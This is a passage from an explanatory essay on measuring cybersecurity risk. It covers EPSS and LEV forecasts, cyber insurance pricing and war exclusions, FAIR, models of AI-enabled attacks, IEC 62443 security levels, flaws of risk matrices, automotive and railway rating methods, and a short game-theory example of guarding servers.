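Choosing 5% at random would have caught about two of the 40 flaws from 2025, so EPSS did eight times better than chance. The weak result for early 2026 does not prove that EPSS got worse, because even if it caught 40% of such flaws on average, it would catch three or fewer out of 11 about 30% of the time. The CVSS results also depended heavily on luck. Among the 2026 flaws, 1,434 tied at a score of 9.8 for 589 places, and Martinuz and Ceravolo found that different ways of breaking the tie would have caught from one to five.

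The test was harder than the task EPSS was built for. CISA lists only a fraction of the flaws that sensors detect attackers trying to exploit, and the owner had to look six months ahead instead of one. EPSS would also have done better with daily updates. One flaw published on 19 December 2025 scored 0.035 after a week and 0.638 after a month, well before CISA listed it in March.

For many flaws, a month is too long to wait. CISA had listed 92 of the flaws from 2025 by the thirtieth day, including 70 by the seventh. It added fewer than half as many in the following 180 days. Martinuz and Ceravolo had to leave out the 92 because there was nothing left to forecast. *FORGE* (2026) cites work that points to the same difficulty. Parla and Gordeychik both found that EPSS scores were often low when CISA listed a flaw, and Parla found that some flaws had no score yet.

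### Turning monthly forecasts into a longer one

An owner may also want to know whether attackers have used a flaw at any time since its publication. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, proposed a way to estimate this from old EPSS scores. Peter Mell worked at NIST, which published the proposal, and Jonathan Spring at CISA. They divide the time since publication into 30-day windows and take the EPSS score from the first day of each. If these scores are e₁, e₂ and so on up to eₙ, then

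LEV = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

If the last window is shorter than 30 days, its score shrinks in proportion. Twelve full windows with a score of 0.05 each give a LEV of 1 − 0.95¹², or about 0.46. In a real example, a flaw in a WordPress add-on never scored above 0.16 in any window, but its LEV was 0.70 after 20 windows.

The calculation works if the windows are independent, meaning that a month without attacks doesn't change the chance of an attack in the next. Suppose that attackers try the same 5% of a group of flaws every month and never touch the rest, and that nobody can tell which are which. A score of 0.05 for each flaw then matches the share that attackers try each month. But the chance that attackers try a given flaw during the year is also 5%, not 46%. The monthly forecasts can therefore pass every calibration test while the yearly figure is about nine times the true one.

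Mell and Spring acknowledge that LEV may wrongly assume independence, but they present it as a lower bound. They argue that attackers tend to return to a flaw they have used before, so EPSS, which ignores past attacks, scores such flaws too low. That is true of flaws attackers have already used, but each factor in the formula concerns a flaw they have not yet used, and by the same argument EPSS scores those flaws too high. FIRST expects that a model with access to recent attacks would "dramatically lower" the probability for flaws without any. So if attacks persist from month to month, LEV is more likely to be too high than too low.

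Mell and Spring estimated that attackers had used 14.6% of all published flaws, while Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reported observed exploitation of about 6%. Dependence between months may explain some of the gap. The first version of EPSS also forecast exploitation over a whole year instead of 30 days, so reusing its scores every month counts the same risk several times. For flaws published since the third version came out in March 2023, Mell and Spring's estimate was only 1.5%.

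LEV can still help people decide which flaws to investigate. Several hundred flaws had a value close to 1, and many were missing from the catalogues of exploited flaws that Mell and Spring checked. But fewer than 60% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had an LEV above 0.1. Mell and Spring said the margin of error was unknown and asked companies for the data to measure it.

### Why EPSS works, and for whom

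EPSS has advantages that most security forecasters lack. It covers more than 318,000 flaws, and its developers can check its forecasts against thousands of exploitation attempts every month. Because it forecasts only 30 days ahead, a change in attackers' habits soon appears in the data. The third version became slightly less accurate over two years, and the developers replaced it. Mass attackers also keep using old flaws. Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts targeted flaws more than ten years old.

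A high EPSS score does not mean that a particular owner is likely to suffer a breach. The score takes no account of the owner's defences or of the harm an attack would do. Cyentia also found that less than 5% of exploited flaws reach more than 10% of organisations. If a flaw has a score of 0.9 and attackers try it at one organisation in fifty, a typical owner's chance of seeing an attempt is about 2%, and the chance of a successful attack is lower. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining scores to find the chance that attackers will exploit at least one flaw on a given laptop, but the combined figure is the chance that attackers will try at least one of those flaws somewhere, not necessarily on that laptop.

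The sensors mainly watch computers that face the public internet, and they detect only attacks that match an existing signature. Jacobs and colleagues therefore think their data represent mass exploitation but are less suited to industrial control systems and medical devices. EPSS also gives no score to stolen passwords, bad settings or unpublished flaws.

A targeted attacker could use the scores against the defender, as in Brown and Cox's example of the leaked ranking. EPSS is public, and an owner who follows it leaves flaws with low scores unpatched. An intelligence service targeting that owner could exploit one of them. The score might still be correct, because a single attack hardly changes the worldwide average, but it would have misled the victim.

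### What insurers can and cannot price

Insurers lose money when their estimates are too low, so their results are another test of security probabilities. The usual measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. According to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the average for the 20 largest cyber insurers in the United States rose from about 45% in 2019 to about 67% in 2020. The rise came as criminals turned to ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In response, insurers more than doubled their prices by the end of 2021 and refused clients without basic protections, such as a second proof of identity for remote access. By 2022 the loss ratio was back to around 45%.

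The experience of those years supports the use of probability for common attacks. Past claims did not predict the wave of ransomware, but insurers sell policies for one year at a time, cap what they pay on each, and can change their prices when they see they were wrong. But premiums are a poor guide to what insurers believe about risk, since prices fall when more insurers compete for clients. The broker Marsh recorded falling cyber insurance prices throughout 2025, while AI models were rapidly getting better at attacks.

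A low loss ratio does not prove that the price is right. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million a year, pays $45 million in ordinary claims, and has a 4% chance each year of a disaster that costs $1 billion. Its loss ratio is 45% in most years, but its costs average $85 million a year because the disaster adds an expected $40 million. The insurer has a 66% chance of going ten years without a disaster, so a decade of good results is weak evidence that it has charged enough to cover one.

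Insurers fear a single event that hits many clients. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. The expected cost is $100 million. If the claims are independent, the actual cost will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million. If all the clients depend on the same software and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Henderson and colleagues' claims data suggest that real events lie between these extremes, with a very heavy tail.

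NotPetya came close to such an event. In June 2017, attackers put destructive software into an update of a Ukrainian tax program, and it spread to companies around the world. The American and British governments later identified the attackers as Russian military hackers, and the White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. An analyst who had counted criminal attacks on drug manufacturers would have learned nothing about this danger to Merck, a drug manufacturer that lost about $1.4 billion even though it was not the target.

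Merck claimed under property policies that covered "all risks". Its insurers had set the premiums without much thought of computer attacks, and some refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. The food company Mondelez and Zurich settled a similar dispute, over a claim of about $100 million, in 2022.

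Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, then told its members to exclude the worst of these events explicitly. Since 31 March 2023, new and renewed standalone cyber policies there must exclude war and any state-backed attack that seriously impairs a country's ability to function. An insurer must decide who was behind an attack and how badly it hurt a country, and clients may dispute both.

Insurers' exclusion of these attacks shows that the risk is too concentrated for them to carry. It is weaker evidence that nobody can estimate the probability, though critics of PRA can point out that specialists with money at stake chose to exclude the attacks instead of estimating it. Insurers have long excluded war from ordinary property policies too, partly because the claims would arrive all at once and could bankrupt them. An insurer with $5 billion in capital would refuse to cover a $100 billion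 attack even if it knew the exact probability.

Insurers have begun to treat AI in the same way, though mainly in other kinds of policy. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion of AI-related claims for several types of liability insurance. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. These exclusions are aimed more at harm such as a chatbot's bad advice than at break-ins. Some cyber insurers have done the opposite. In 2024, for instance, Coalition added wording to confirm that its policies cover attacks carried out with AI and payments that employees make after hearing a faked voice.

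### Does every budget contain a probability?

Hubbard and Seiersen, who advocate calibration training for security experts, also argue that people who refuse to state a probability still use one when they make decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 a year and protects against a $10 million breach. On average, it pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of the breach by at least two percentage points. A manager who buys or rejects it acts as if they had judged whether the reduction is that large. Hubbard and Seiersen argue that it is better to state the figure openly so that other people can question it.

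Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which the risk specialist Jack Jones developed, puts this into practice. The analyst estimates how often attackers will act against something valuable, the probability that their capability exceeds the strength of its defences, and the loss if they succeed. Multiplying the first two gives the number of successful attacks per year. FIRST suggests EPSS as one of the inputs. The analyst enters each estimate as a range, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from these ranges and plots how often losses exceed each size. FAIR can therefore represent heavy-tailed losses if the analyst chooses a suitable distribution.

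The argument from budgets is right about consistency but slightly overstated. Buying the safeguard shows only that the manager's estimate is above some minimum, and only if the manager cares just about average losses. Many companies buy safeguards because a law, a client or an insurer requires them. If a $10 million loss would ruin a company, it might sensibly pay $200,000 to lower the chance of that loss by one percentage point, even though this reduces its average loss by only $100,000.

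Critics of FAIR say its results are falsely precise. Suppose an expert thinks a $10 million breach will happen between once in 100 years and once in five. If the analyst treats every yearly frequency between 0.01 and 0.2 as equally likely, the expected loss is $1.05 million a year, and a simulation with 100,000 random draws will estimate this average to within a few thousand dollars. If the analyst instead treats each doubling of the frequency as equally likely, the same range gives about $634,000. A safeguard that costs $800,000 a year and prevents the breach is worth buying under the first assumption but not the second. Nothing the expert said favours either assumption, and more random draws will not show which is right.

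Hubbard would answer that a grade of "moderate" hides the same uncertainty and makes it impossible to discuss. In this example the FAIR analyst can at least see that the decision depends on the shape of the distribution, and can tell the manager. But a report that gives only the average of $1.05 million is misleading. Later events can also prove a probability wrong, whereas "moderate" fits almost any outcome. Forecasts of infected laptops and EPSS scores can be checked within weeks. A forecast of a breach that may come once in a century probably can't be checked during the analyst's career, so the number is useful mainly for exposing disagreements.

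### Models of AI-enabled attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, applies the same arithmetic to criminals who use AI. It presents nine models of different types of attack. Each splits an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do. Human experts and language models acting as experts estimated how these quantities depend on an AI system's scores in two tests of hacking ability. A computer then combined the estimates by random draws, as in FAIR.

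Modest improvements to each step of an attack compound. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time. Errors compound too, so an analyst who overestimates each of the four main quantities by a factor of two overestimates the harm by a factor of sixteen.

How far anyone can check these inputs varies a great deal:

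| Input | Available check |
|---|---|
| The AI system's test scores | Anyone with access to the system can repeat the tests |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | Experiments on simulated networks, mostly without active defenders |
| Number of attackers and attempts | AI companies' reports of misuse of their own services |
| Harm from a successful attack | Insurance claims and breach reports, with many gaps |
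| How test scores translate into real attacks | Very little so far |

The last row matters most, because the models depend on it to turn a test result into a forecast. To check it, researchers would need to compare the scores of successive AI systems with how many attacks used them and how often those attacks succeeded. Only fragments of such data exist. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. That gives a rough success rate for one group using one model. Nobody can collect similar figures for open-weight models, because attackers can run them on their own computers.

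Asking language models to play experts does not fill the gap, because the models were trained on much of what the human experts have read. Agreement between the two may mean only that both rely on the same reports. The models are more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack a better AI system would speed up most. An error in the assumed number of attackers cancels out of such a comparison but carries over in full to an estimate of next year's losses.

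## Engineering standards that rate the attacker instead of the likelihood

Nobody has reliable counts of the attackers who might target a particular factory or railway, but engineers still have to decide how well to protect it. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, lets them base that decision on a description of the attacker. It defines four security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker a system must withstand, and lists the protective measures for each level. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly develop the series.

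### Zones, conduits and four levels

Engineers who apply IEC 62443 first divide a system into zones, which are groups of equipment, software and people with the same security requirements. The controlled connections between zones are called conduits. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) gives an example in which two safety-related zones exchange data through an encrypted tunnel. The conduit consists of the gateways at either end and the connection between them. If the zones have different security requirements, the conduit may have to filter the traffic or carry it in only one direction.

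The requirements fall into seven groups: identifying users, controlling what they may do, protecting the system's integrity, keeping data confidential, restricting data flows, responding to security events in time, and keeping resources available. Each group's requirements become stricter as the level rises. The last column of the table below shows this for people who log in, using a worksheet from the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021).

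| Level | What the system must withstand | Check on people logging in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | Everyone has to identify themselves |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | Each person also has a unique identity |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation | A second proof of identity from untrusted networks |
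| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, knowledge of control systems and high motivation | A second proof of identity from every network |

At level 3, a leaked password like the one criminals used against Colonial Pipeline is not enough to log in from outside. An engineer can specify this protection and an inspector can check it, even if neither knows how many criminals are interested in the plant.

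A zone can have a different level for each of the seven groups of requirements, so its full specification is a list of seven numbers, such as (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2). There are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible lists. Railway signalling, for example, needs strong protection of integrity because a false signal can cause a collision, but confidentiality often matters little, and Braband notes that encrypting all data can complicate testing and maintenance. Engineers draw up three lists: the levels a zone needs (the target), the levels its components can reach when configured correctly (the capability), and the levels the finished system reaches (the achieved level).

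### The formula in the 2015 draft

The series still needed a procedure for choosing the target. In August 2015, a draft of Part 3-2 proposed one, with an example calculation that looked much like traditional risk assessment. Assessors would rank the likelihood of a threat from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and its impact from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), then multiply the two ranks to get a risk score R. The draft set the tolerable risk at 4 without giving a reason, and calculated the target level as

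SL-T = min{4, ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋}

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

| Risk score R | R/4 − 1/4 | Target level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 3 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 4 |

The cap of 4 matters only for the highest score, 25, which would otherwise give level 6. (Braband also works out the levels for scores of 7 and 17, but no two ranks from 1 to 5 have those products.)

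Under this formula, a threat with a major impact and a remote likelihood scores 4 × 1 = 4 and gets level 0, which means no protection. Braband objected that every safety-related system needs protection against at least human error and foreseeable misuse. Meeting level 1 would not be a heavy burden on railways. Part 3-3, the catalogue of requirements, lists 41 for level 1. Braband found that railway safety standards directly cover more than half of them and that signalling systems usually meet about another quarter as good practice.

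The formula also produces only one number, but the series requires seven, one for each group. Using the same number for every group would force many plants to meet strict confidentiality requirements they don't need.

Braband's main objection is that the formula treats a level as an amount of risk reduction, while the rest of the series defines it by a type of attacker. A score of 16, which is four times the tolerable risk, gives level 3. The draft did not explain why a risk of that size calls for protection against attackers with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems rather than some other kind.

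### Why ranks cannot be multiplied

Likelihood and impact ranks are ordinal, so they show order but not the distance between ranks. An impact of 3 is worse than an impact of 2, but it might be twice as bad or fifty times as bad. Braband points out that the letters A to E would work equally well as labels, and multiplying B by C would have no clear meaning.

Attaching real quantities to the ranks does not rescue the multiplication. Suppose the five likelihoods run from once in 10,000 years to once a year, and the five impacts from $10,000 to $100 million, with each step ten times the one before:

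| Likelihood and impact | Score | Target level | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote (1), major (4) | 4 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Remote (1), critical (5) | 5 | 1 | $10,000 |
| Unlikely (2), moderate (3) | 6 | 1 | $1,000 |
| Possible (3), moderate (3) | 9 | 2 | $10,000 |

The threat that scores 5 has ten times the expected loss of the threat that scores 6. The threats that score 5 and 9 have the same expected loss but get different levels, as do the threats that score 4 and 6.

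Adding the ranks would work on this scale, because adding exponents multiplies the quantities. The sums are 5, 6, 5 and 6, which matches the order of the expected losses. In 1979 the National Bureau of Standards graded losses and frequencies by powers of ten and added the grades. But addition is correct only if every step on both scales multiplies by the same factor, and assessors who choose between "unlikely" and "possible" rarely have such a factor in mind.

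Reliability engineers have had the same problem with the risk priority number, a score they also get by multiplying ranks. Braband shows that two failures with the same number can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand, and the standard for that method now includes warnings about this.

A risk matrix, a grid that gives each combination of likelihood and impact a colour or rating, avoids the multiplication but has other problems. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Tony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, mostly because so many different risks share a rating.

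Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. In a grid with two classes per scale, divided at a 50% chance and a $50 million loss, a threat with a 40% chance of a $35 million loss is rated "low" because it falls in the lower class on both scales. Its expected loss is $14 million. A threat with a 65% chance of a $10 million loss is rated "medium", although its expected loss is only $6.5 million. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when frequent events tend to be small and rare events large. Security incidents tend to follow that pattern.

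Cox also proved that if the top rating always means more risk than the bottom one, no cell in the lowest likelihood class can have the top rating. That class includes likelihoods close to zero, where even the largest loss on the scale has almost no expected loss. A safety authority that wants to give a very unlikely catastrophe the top rating therefore has to accept that some top-rated risks may be no larger than some bottom-rated ones, or admit that it cares about something besides expected loss.

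### What the published standard requires

The draft failed its vote, and work on Part 3-2 started again. IEC (2020) published the final version in June 2020, and it remains in use. Singapore, for example, issued a national edition, *SS IEC 62443-3-2* (Singapore Standards, 2026).

The rewritten standard still uses likelihood. As the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance explains, assessors begin by assuming that an attack succeeds and looking at the consequences. If the risk is more than the owner can tolerate, they carry out a detailed assessment of each zone and conduit. They must then determine how likely each threat is without countermeasures, work out the risk, set a target level, and reassess likelihood and impact with the countermeasures in place. The standard includes several example risk matrices, but only in an informative annex that users are free to ignore. Each organisation chooses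 its own method for setting the level.

The Alliance's own example sets the level by how far the likelihood has to fall. In its matrix, the most severe type of attack is a "high" risk in the second-highest likelihood row and a "medium" risk two rows below. An owner who accepts medium risk would need level 2, assuming each additional level reduces risk about tenfold. The guide offers no evidence for that factor. Braband's objection to the draft also applies, because a second proof of identity may block nearly all attacks that use stolen passwords but do nothing against a flaw like Log4Shell.

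The guide also numbers its likelihoods inconsistently. In the matrix, 5 marks the most likely attacks, but in the accompanying scale, 5 marks attacks expected less than once in 100,000 years. An assessor who copied a 5 from the scale to the matrix would rate the least likely attacks as the most likely.

### The German railway guideline

DIN VDE V 0831-104, a German guideline for railway signalling from 2015, comes closer to removing likelihood from the choice of level. Braband describes the procedure. If assessors do not have to expect malicious attacks on a zone, it gets level 1. Otherwise they consider which types of attacker are realistic, score the resources and know-how of each from 2 to 4, and look up a provisional level:

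| | Low resources (2) | Medium resources (3) | Extended resources (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common know-how (2) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| System-specific know-how (3) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extended know-how (4) | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Resources count for slightly more than know-how because a rich attacker can hire specialists. An attacker with extended resources and only common know-how leads to level 4, while a highly skilled attacker with little money leads to level 3. If several types of attacker are realistic, the highest level applies. Assessors do not score motivation separately, because it depends on whether attackers can act remotely and avoid identification.

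The assessors then ask three questions. Does the attacker have to come to the site? Could investigators trace the attacker and collect enough evidence to identify them? Would the attack have little or no effect on safety? Each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, and the final level is

SL = provisional level − max{site, traceable, limited impact}

For example, the table gives a provisional level of 3 for a criminal gang with medium resources (3) and system-specific know-how (3) that wants to manipulate trackside equipment. If the gang can attack the equipment only on site, the final level is 2. It would still be 2 if investigators could also trace the gang, because the formula subtracts the largest of the three values, not their sum.

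In principle, assessors should repeat this for all seven groups of requirements. Braband suggests a shortcut for signalling. Confidentiality and availability always get level 1 because they have little effect on safety, and the other five groups share the calculated level. This leaves only four of the 16,384 possible lists of levels. For the gang in the example, the list is (2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1).

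This arithmetic is legitimate for ranks, because moving down one level requires only that the levels have an order, and a committee chose every entry in the table directly. But the rule gives very different circumstances equal weight. The level drops as much when an attacker has to climb a fence as when the attack cannot hurt anybody. Traceability may deter a gang that fears arrest, but it is less likely to deter a foreign intelligence service whose officers will never stand trial.

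The low level for availability also reflects the shortcut's focus on safety. In August 2023, saboteurs in Poland halted about 20 trains by broadcasting an emergency stop signal that the railway's old radio system did not authenticate. A stopped train is usually safe, so such an attack matters little in a safety assessment. An operator who wants to keep trains running needs stronger requirements than the shortcut provides.

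### Keeping the risk matrix as a check

Braband expected critics to say that the German guideline focuses too much on attackers' abilities and does not examine all the ways they might attack. The combined method therefore brings back the risk matrix, but only as a check. Assessors choose levels from the type of attacker, for example (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1), and assume that the corresponding measures are in place. Then, without multiplying anything, they put each attack scenario in a cell of a matrix whose colours everyone agreed on beforehand.

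If every safety-related scenario falls in a tolerable cell, the assessors keep the levels they chose. If a scenario falls in a red cell, they probably chose too low a level. The scenario may instead be unrelated to safety, such as damage to a company's reputation after a data leak, in which case the company needs further requirements outside the safety case.

The 2016 paper also describes how to set the levels from the bottom up. In Braband's example, the assessors start with level 1 in every group and look for scenarios that are still too risky. One scenario shows weak control over users, so they raise the first two groups to get (2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Another shows a problem with integrity, so they try (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and, if that is not enough, (2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1). They have to reassess every scenario after each change, because a measure that fixes one problem can affect others.

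The matrix brings back likelihood ratings and the faults Cox found in them, but less depends on the ratings here. In the draft formula, a wrong likelihood rank could change the level directly, whereas here it makes the assessors look again. This check is only useful if it is somewhat independent. If the same experts choose the attacker and fill in the matrix, they may make the same mistake twice. When the level and the matrix disagree, the method leaves the experts to decide which to believe.

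### Rating the effort an attack takes

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, has evaluators rate an attack by the effort needed to exploit a flaw. Its methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), calls this effort the attack potential. Evaluators judge it from the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity and equipment required, then assign a grade such as basic, enhanced-basic, moderate or high.

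A product that has to resist attackers with basic potential fails if the evaluators find a flaw that such an attacker could exploit. Evaluators do not have to test for attacks that require more effort, but they must report any they discover as residual vulnerabilities. The rating is a coarse version of the effort to breach that Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure, with a few grades instead of a curve. Evaluators also try to break into the product, which provides better evidence than a checklist of features.

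ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, has assessors combine an attack's impact with its feasibility instead of its likelihood. One of the standard's three example methods for rating feasibility adds up points for the five factors from the Common Criteria, and a higher total means a harder attack. Up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

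Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, show how unstable these ratings can be. Suppose an attacker wants to use an electromagnetic pulse to make a car's control unit skip a security check. The first person to do this is an expert (6 points) who needs up to six months (17) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 27. After somebody publishes the method, a merely proficient attacker (3) with the same equipment (4) can do it within a month (4), for a total of 11. An owner with unlimited access to the car adds no points, but a thief who has to remove and replace the unit unnoticed adds 10:

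| | Car's owner | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 27 (very low) | 37 (very low) |
| After publication | 11 (high) | 21 (low) |

The control unit is the same in all four cases. Breier and Hou found one kind of attack that could receive any of the four ratings, depending on the state of knowledge and the attacker. When the impact was major, its risk value ranged from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale. They also cite Greiner and colleagues, who reported from within the car industry that the points method gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently.

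The other two example methods are more stable, but only because they rate every attack that needs physical access as very low. One does this directly. The other uses part of the CVSS formula, which gives such an attack at most 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. An open debugging port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a tested secure chip. In seven of ten published attacks on car components, researchers used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function.

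Smart card evaluators deal with part of this problem by rating the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Breier and Hou propose that assessors also treat a hardware component as unable to resist attacks until there is evidence that it can. Both changes would make the ratings more cautious, but assessors would still have to decide which attacker to consider.

### Worst cases on railways and in nuclear plants

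The European railways' newer specifications use both attacker ratings and likelihood. *Initial Risk Assessment* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership EU-Rail, rates only the worst effects of a successful attack, which requires no estimate of how likely an attack is. It rates the integrity of signalling components as very high, because manipulating one could kill people, and the availability of the central time service as only middle, because each device's own clock can stay nearly correct for a while.

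EU-Rail's *Detailed Risk Assessment* (2026) used a method from the *(Cyber) Security Guideline* (2023) by the railway groups EUG, OCORA and EULYNX. Assessors take the maximum level from the same table of attacker resources and know-how as in Germany. They set an initial level for each threat according to its impact, subtract one if the attacker has to come to the site, and cap the result at the maximum. After selecting measures, they also grade how exposed and how vulnerable the system is, combine the two grades into a likelihood, and use a matrix to find the remaining risk. They may omit a measure that the level requires if this assessment shows it is unnecessary, so a likelihood rating can override the attacker rating.

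EU-Rail's experts concluded that their measures reduce the risk from "very high" to "medium", the highest rating they accept. They intend the result to serve many railway projects, which saves each one from starting again but could also repeat the same misjudgment across many of them. Under the heading for vulnerabilities, they cite the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which they say requires suppliers to deliver devices without exploitable vulnerabilities. They also cite a process for handling vulnerabilities found later. The legal duty gives suppliers a reason to remove flaws, but it doesn't show that they have found them all.

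Operators of German nuclear plants also start from consequences. According to Gatz and colleagues, they assign each IT system a protection class based on the worst effects its manipulation could have, above all the theft or a large release of nuclear material. Official explanatory papers give classes for typical systems, and an operator who wants to deviate from these must justify it with an assessment of the actual plant. Operators need to repeat their assessments as attackers and systems change, but Gatz and colleagues found no uniform method for this in German nuclear rules or international standards.

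The nuclear rules also include official assumptions about attacks. The German term for these, *Lastannahmen* ("load assumptions"), comes from structural engineering, where it refers to the wind or snow a building must withstand. Authorities like this approach because they can require every operator to plan for the same attacker, as they can require every bridge to withstand the same wind, and nobody has to defend a subjective probability at each approval. But engineers can derive wind loads from long weather records, while the assumed attacker comes mainly from the judgment of experts and officials.

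### Choosing the attacker is also a forecast

The German guideline tells assessors to consider "realistic" attackers, and deciding who is realistic means judging who might attack. EUG, OCORA and EULYNX make this explicit when they suggest that the operator of a small line outside the critical infrastructure might exclude state attackers, because states would not be expected to target it. Among the outside attackers on their list, states, terrorists and competing suppliers lead to level 4, while criminal organisations, activists and hackers lead to level 3. An operator who wants to settle for level 3 must therefore exclude the first three.

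Hubbard and Seiersen's argument about budgets also applies to such an exclusion. Suppose level 4 costs $2 million a year more than level 3 and would prevent an attack causing $1 billion in damage. An operator who decides by average losses and excludes the attacker is acting as if the yearly chance of that attack were below 0.2%, a figure that appears nowhere in the assessment.

The judgment is still easier than a full risk calculation because the operator only has to decide whether the chance is above or below some limit. Two experts who estimate it at 1% and 5% can agree to include the attacker. The operator also doesn't have to multiply the estimate by other doubtful numbers. Near the limit, however, a small difference of opinion can change the requirements for a whole railway. EUG, OCORA and EULYNX require operators to re-check exclusions periodically or be ready to deal with the excluded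 attacker at reasonable speed and cost.

Re-checking is necessary because attackers' abilities change. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance generally expects states to be the best-resourced and most sophisticated attackers, but notes that differences between attackers can shrink over time. Common Criteria evaluators who combine certified components into a larger product must reconsider old vulnerabilities if new technology has made them much easier to exploit. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) has evaluators search the public databases again if their last search was 30 or more days ago. At the 2026 rate, about 9,000 new flaws appear on the CVE list every 30 days. A newer German railway guideline also sets out how to handle newly discovered vulnerabilities and, according to VDE Verlag, includes risk-based deadlines for fixing them.

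Searching again does not keep the levels up to date. Level 2 covers attackers with simple means and general skills, but its catalogue of measures dates from 2013. If a cheap AI agent can now supply the specialised skills, a system can have every measure on the list and still fail to withstand a level 2 attacker. The owner could move to level 3, or the standards committee could make level 2 stricter. On a railway that keeps its signalling for 25 years, either change could mean replacing equipment that passed its inspection.

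Even an up-to-date level describes what engineers designed, not how secure the result is. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) notes that a level sets a target for a zone but does not by itself select the rules that control the zone's network traffic. A firewall could offer every function required at level 3 and still let an attacker through because someone configured it badly. The Orange Book's grades for secure computers had the same weakness.

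Researchers could test the levels more directly with the AI agents that already attack simulated networks. They could build the same control system at levels 1, 2 and 3, let the same agent attack each version many times, and record how often it succeeds and how much computing power it uses. If level 3 took hardly more effort to breach than level 2, the committee would know that the additional measures added little protection against that attacker.

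## Decision methods that do not need a single attack probability

Engineers who rate attackers by capability still have to decide which attackers are realistic, and defenders with limited money have to decide what to protect first. Several methods help with these decisions without requiring a single estimate of how likely an attack is. Defenders can work out the attacker's best choice, plan for a range of probabilities, start from the worst outcomes, or remove the flaws that attackers need.

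### One guard and two servers

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Suppose a company has two servers, one worth 10 and the other worth 5, and one guard that stops any attack on the server it protects. An attacker can attack only one. All past attacks targeted the more valuable server, so the company always guards that one. An attacker who notices this will attack the other server and take 5.

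Now let the company choose at random each day, guarding the first server with probability p. Its expected loss is then:

if the attacker chooses the first server: 10(1 − p)

if the attacker chooses the second server: 5p

The attacker will choose the server with the larger expected loss. Raising p lowers one loss but raises the other, so the company does best where the two are equal. Solving 10 − 10p = 5p gives p = 2/3 and an expected loss of 3.33. At any other p, the attacker can cause a larger expected loss by choosing the better target. At p = 0.8, for example, attacking the second server causes an expected loss of 4.

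The same reasoning gives the probability of each attack. If the attacker chooses the first server with probability q, the company loses an average of 5(1 − q) when it guards the first server and 10q when it guards the second. The attacker makes these losses equal by setting q = 1/3, and so attacks the less valuable server two-thirds of the time. An analyst who relied on past attacks would have expected the attacker to favor the more valuable server.

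The calculation assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the company loses. It also assumes that the attacker may know that p is 2/3 but cannot see where the guard is today. If the attacker can see the guard, randomising raises the company's average loss. The attacker takes 5 on two days out of three and 10 on the third, an average of 6.67, while a company that always guards the first server loses only 5.

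At p = 2/3, the company loses 3.33 on average whichever server the attacker chooses, so the guarantee holds even if the company is wrong about the attacker's goals. If it knew that the attacker wanted only the second server, it could do better by always guarding that one, and would lose nothing. Errors about its own losses are more serious. If the second server is really worth 20, the company loses 13.33 on average from an attack on it at p = 2/3, twice what it would lose with the right mix.

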